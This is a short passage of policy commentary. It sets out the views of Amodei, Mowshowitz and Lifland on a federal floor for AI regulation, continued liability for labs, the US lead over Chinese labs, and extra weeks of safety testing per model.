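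A federal law would bind American labs equally. Amodei wants it to set a floor, so that states could demand more in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. Both also want companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, even if they have followed the rules. That liability would give labs a reason to keep testing when the required minimum time isn't enough.

Such a law would not cover Chinese labs. Amodei thinks the United States has a large enough lead to allow some caution. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. But an American lead of even a few months would leave room to give testers another two or three weeks per model.
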